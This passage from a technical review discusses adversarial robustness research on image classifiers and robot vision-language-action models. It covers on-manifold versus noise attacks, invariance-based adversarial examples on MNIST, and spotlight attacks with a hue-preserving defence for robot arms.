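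Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss changed unevenly as they rotated pictures. This doesn't rule out that classifiers are nearly linear, because a rotation follows a curved path through the space of possible images, and even a linear score can rise and fall along a curved path.

The direction of a nearly flat decision boundary depends on the cues the network uses, so near-linearity alone doesn't determine which image changes are harmful. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that coarse patterns fooled an ImageNet network with much smaller changes to the image than fine patterns did, a difference that couldn't be predicted from the boundary's flatness alone.

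### Partial cues

A classifier can come to depend on a cue that is useful on the test set but fails after a transformation. Michaeli and colleagues show this with networks that classify three-dimensional shapes stored as sets of points. Information about orientation helped on upright objects, where a network that received it scored 88.0%, compared with 83.7% for a rotation-invariant network. When they turned the objects without updating that information, the first network's accuracy fell to 14.8%, while the invariant network kept 83.6%.

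In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) ask whether adversarial images are still plausible members of their class. They assume that plausible images form a manifold, a thin, smooth set within pixel space. An ordinary noise attack can leave this set, while an on-manifold attack must stay inside it.

To know the set exactly, they built a dataset called FONTS, which contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by up to 90 degrees either way. The program that draws the letters is differentiable, so an attacker can use the loss gradient to adjust its settings. The on-manifold attack is a structured attack because it changed these settings, each by up to 0.3. The noise attack changed each pixel by up to the same amount.

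Stutz and colleagues looked for the plausible image nearest to each of 4,377 noise-based adversarial images. It was almost always the original picture, so the noise had moved the picture almost perpendicular to the set of plausible images.

The loss gradient g can explain these failures. If a well-trained network has the same low loss for all plausible versions of a picture, then Pg, the projection of g onto directions along the set of those versions, is zero. When a small step in hue or angle raises the loss, Pg isn't zero, and the network hasn't fully learned to ignore that change.

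### Is robustness to plausible changes the same as generalisation?

In the main experiment, Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks at each size. They measured attack success only on images that the network had classified correctly. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, but the success rate of the noise attack hardly changed. For one simple type of network, the noise attack's success rate stayed near 100% whatever the test error.

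"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" concludes that robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new images correctly. On this view, an on-manifold adversarial image is an ordinary test error that the attacker has deliberately searched for. More data or better training should make such errors rarer, but noise attacks are a separate problem.

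Their training results support this. On-manifold adversarial training lowered the test error on FONTS, especially with few training images. For handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, where the true set is unknown, they trained on worst-case shifts, shears, scalings and rotations instead. This lowered the test error more than random transformations did, consistent with the gains from worst-of-ten training in later work. Noise training, by contrast, needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training on FONTS.

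Outside FONTS, researchers have to model the set of plausible images, which is difficult. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate image generator for each class, so that an altered 5 would remain a 5, but the generators sometimes produced misshapen characters. The link between test error and attack success was weaker for clothing, and most of the adversarial faces looked unrealistic.

When one generator was used for all classes, some attacks turned a picture into a real member of another class, even with a limit of 0.1 on each setting. Training on these pictures gave slightly worse accuracy than ordinary training. The method therefore depends on a generator that doesn't cross the boundaries between classes, and those boundaries are much of what the classifier has to learn.

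A classifier with a low average error can still have a high worst-case error. The CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked was accurate on ordinary pictures, but rotations and shifts could fool it on nearly all of them. Someone could reply that tilted photographs with black corners are rare in CIFAR-10 and so lie outside its set of plausible images. But if "plausible" means typical of the dataset, a classifier can generalise well without handling every change that people easily ignore.

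### When the label should change

Classifiers can also make the opposite error and keep the same label after the picture's true class has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such pictures invariance-based adversarial examples. They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could resist large perturbations.

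For each of 100 digits, researchers looked for a close training image from another class, which they could rotate, shift, shear or resize. They then made the original more like that image, changing each pixel by no more than 0.3 or 0.4. Forty people labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new class, which happened for 21% of the images with the smaller limit and 37% with the larger. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand within the larger limit, 88% changed class.

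When tested on automatically altered pictures that were made with the smaller limit and that people had relabelled, an undefended network predicted the new label for 33%, while a network trained on PGD noise of up to 0.3 predicted it for none. These figures come from only about 20 pictures, but networks trained on stronger noise consistently did worse on this test.

A network can be provably robust to noise and still make this error. One MNIST network was proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any noise of up to 0.4. On the 100 pictures that the algorithm had altered within that limit, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that noise of this size never changes what the picture shows.

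No single norm budget can include every harmless change to every picture and exclude every change of class. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A network that ignores all changes of that length will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one with a much smaller budget may still react to harmless noise. Finding a distance that always separated harmless changes from changes of class would amount to solving the classification problem.

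Excessive invariance doesn't lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, because some simple cues are both predictive and hard to disturb. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and noise doesn't easily change it. But the cue can fail, because someone can draw an 8 with thin lines. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to noise training, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained on large noise still did worse than an undefended network.

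### Robots that stopped using colour

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found excessive invariance to colour in vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera pictures and written instructions. They first attacked the models with a simulated spotlight, using 300 trials to choose its height, width, brightness and colour. On three sets of tasks, the model SmolVLA succeeded 58.4% to 89.4% of the time under normal light and never under the spotlight.

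One defence was to train SmolVLA on pictures with random changes of hue (anywhere on the colour wheel), saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. This seemed to work on the first set of tasks, where the model then succeeded 79.4% of the time under normal light and 78.8% under the spotlight.

But the defended model had largely stopped using colour. When Watanabe and colleagues converted the camera pictures to greyscale, the undefended model's success rate on those tasks fell from 81.2% to zero, while the defended model still succeeded 80.1% of the time. The simulated tasks rarely required the robot to tell two objects apart by colour alone, so the ordinary test hadn't revealed the loss.

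They then tested a real robot arm on picking up either a red or a blue ball, and in a harder test either a red or a pink object. Their remedy, ChromaGuard, keeps the other random changes but leaves hue fixed. The table gives SmolVLA's success rates.

| Training changes | Red or blue, normal light | Red or blue, spotlight | Red or pink, normal light | Red or pink, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
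| None | 78.8% | 21.3% | 65.0% | 20.0% |
| All, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| All except hue | 95.0% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 72.5% |

After training with hue changes, 90% of the model's failures on the red-or-blue task under normal light came from picking up the wrong ball. These errors come from the training data. Turning the hue by 180 degrees makes a red ball cyan, but the training example still pairs it with the word "red" and a demonstration of the robot picking it up. The change isn't label-preserving for this task, so the model learned that colour words don't have to match colours.

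Each red-or-blue result comes from 80 trials and has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, much smaller than the difference between the two kinds of training. Success also depended on the wide changes in brightness. When Watanabe and colleagues fixed brightness as well as hue, success fell to 67.5% under normal light and 60.0% under the spotlight.

Discouraging a model from using colour doesn't always work this well. Training partly on stylised pictures favours shape over texture, but in the hue-rotation comparison by Kihara and colleagues, the network trained this way kept most of its sensitivity to hue. The robot models stopped using colour because their training varied hue directly.

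Leaving hue fixed helped a second robot model, π0.5, much less. It chose successfully between the red and blue balls 47.5% of the time when trained without any colour changes, and 51.3% with ChromaGuard. In both cases, most of its failures came from picking up the wrong colour ball. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the model's original training had left it poor at telling colours apart, a problem that a training method can't fix by only preserving colour information.
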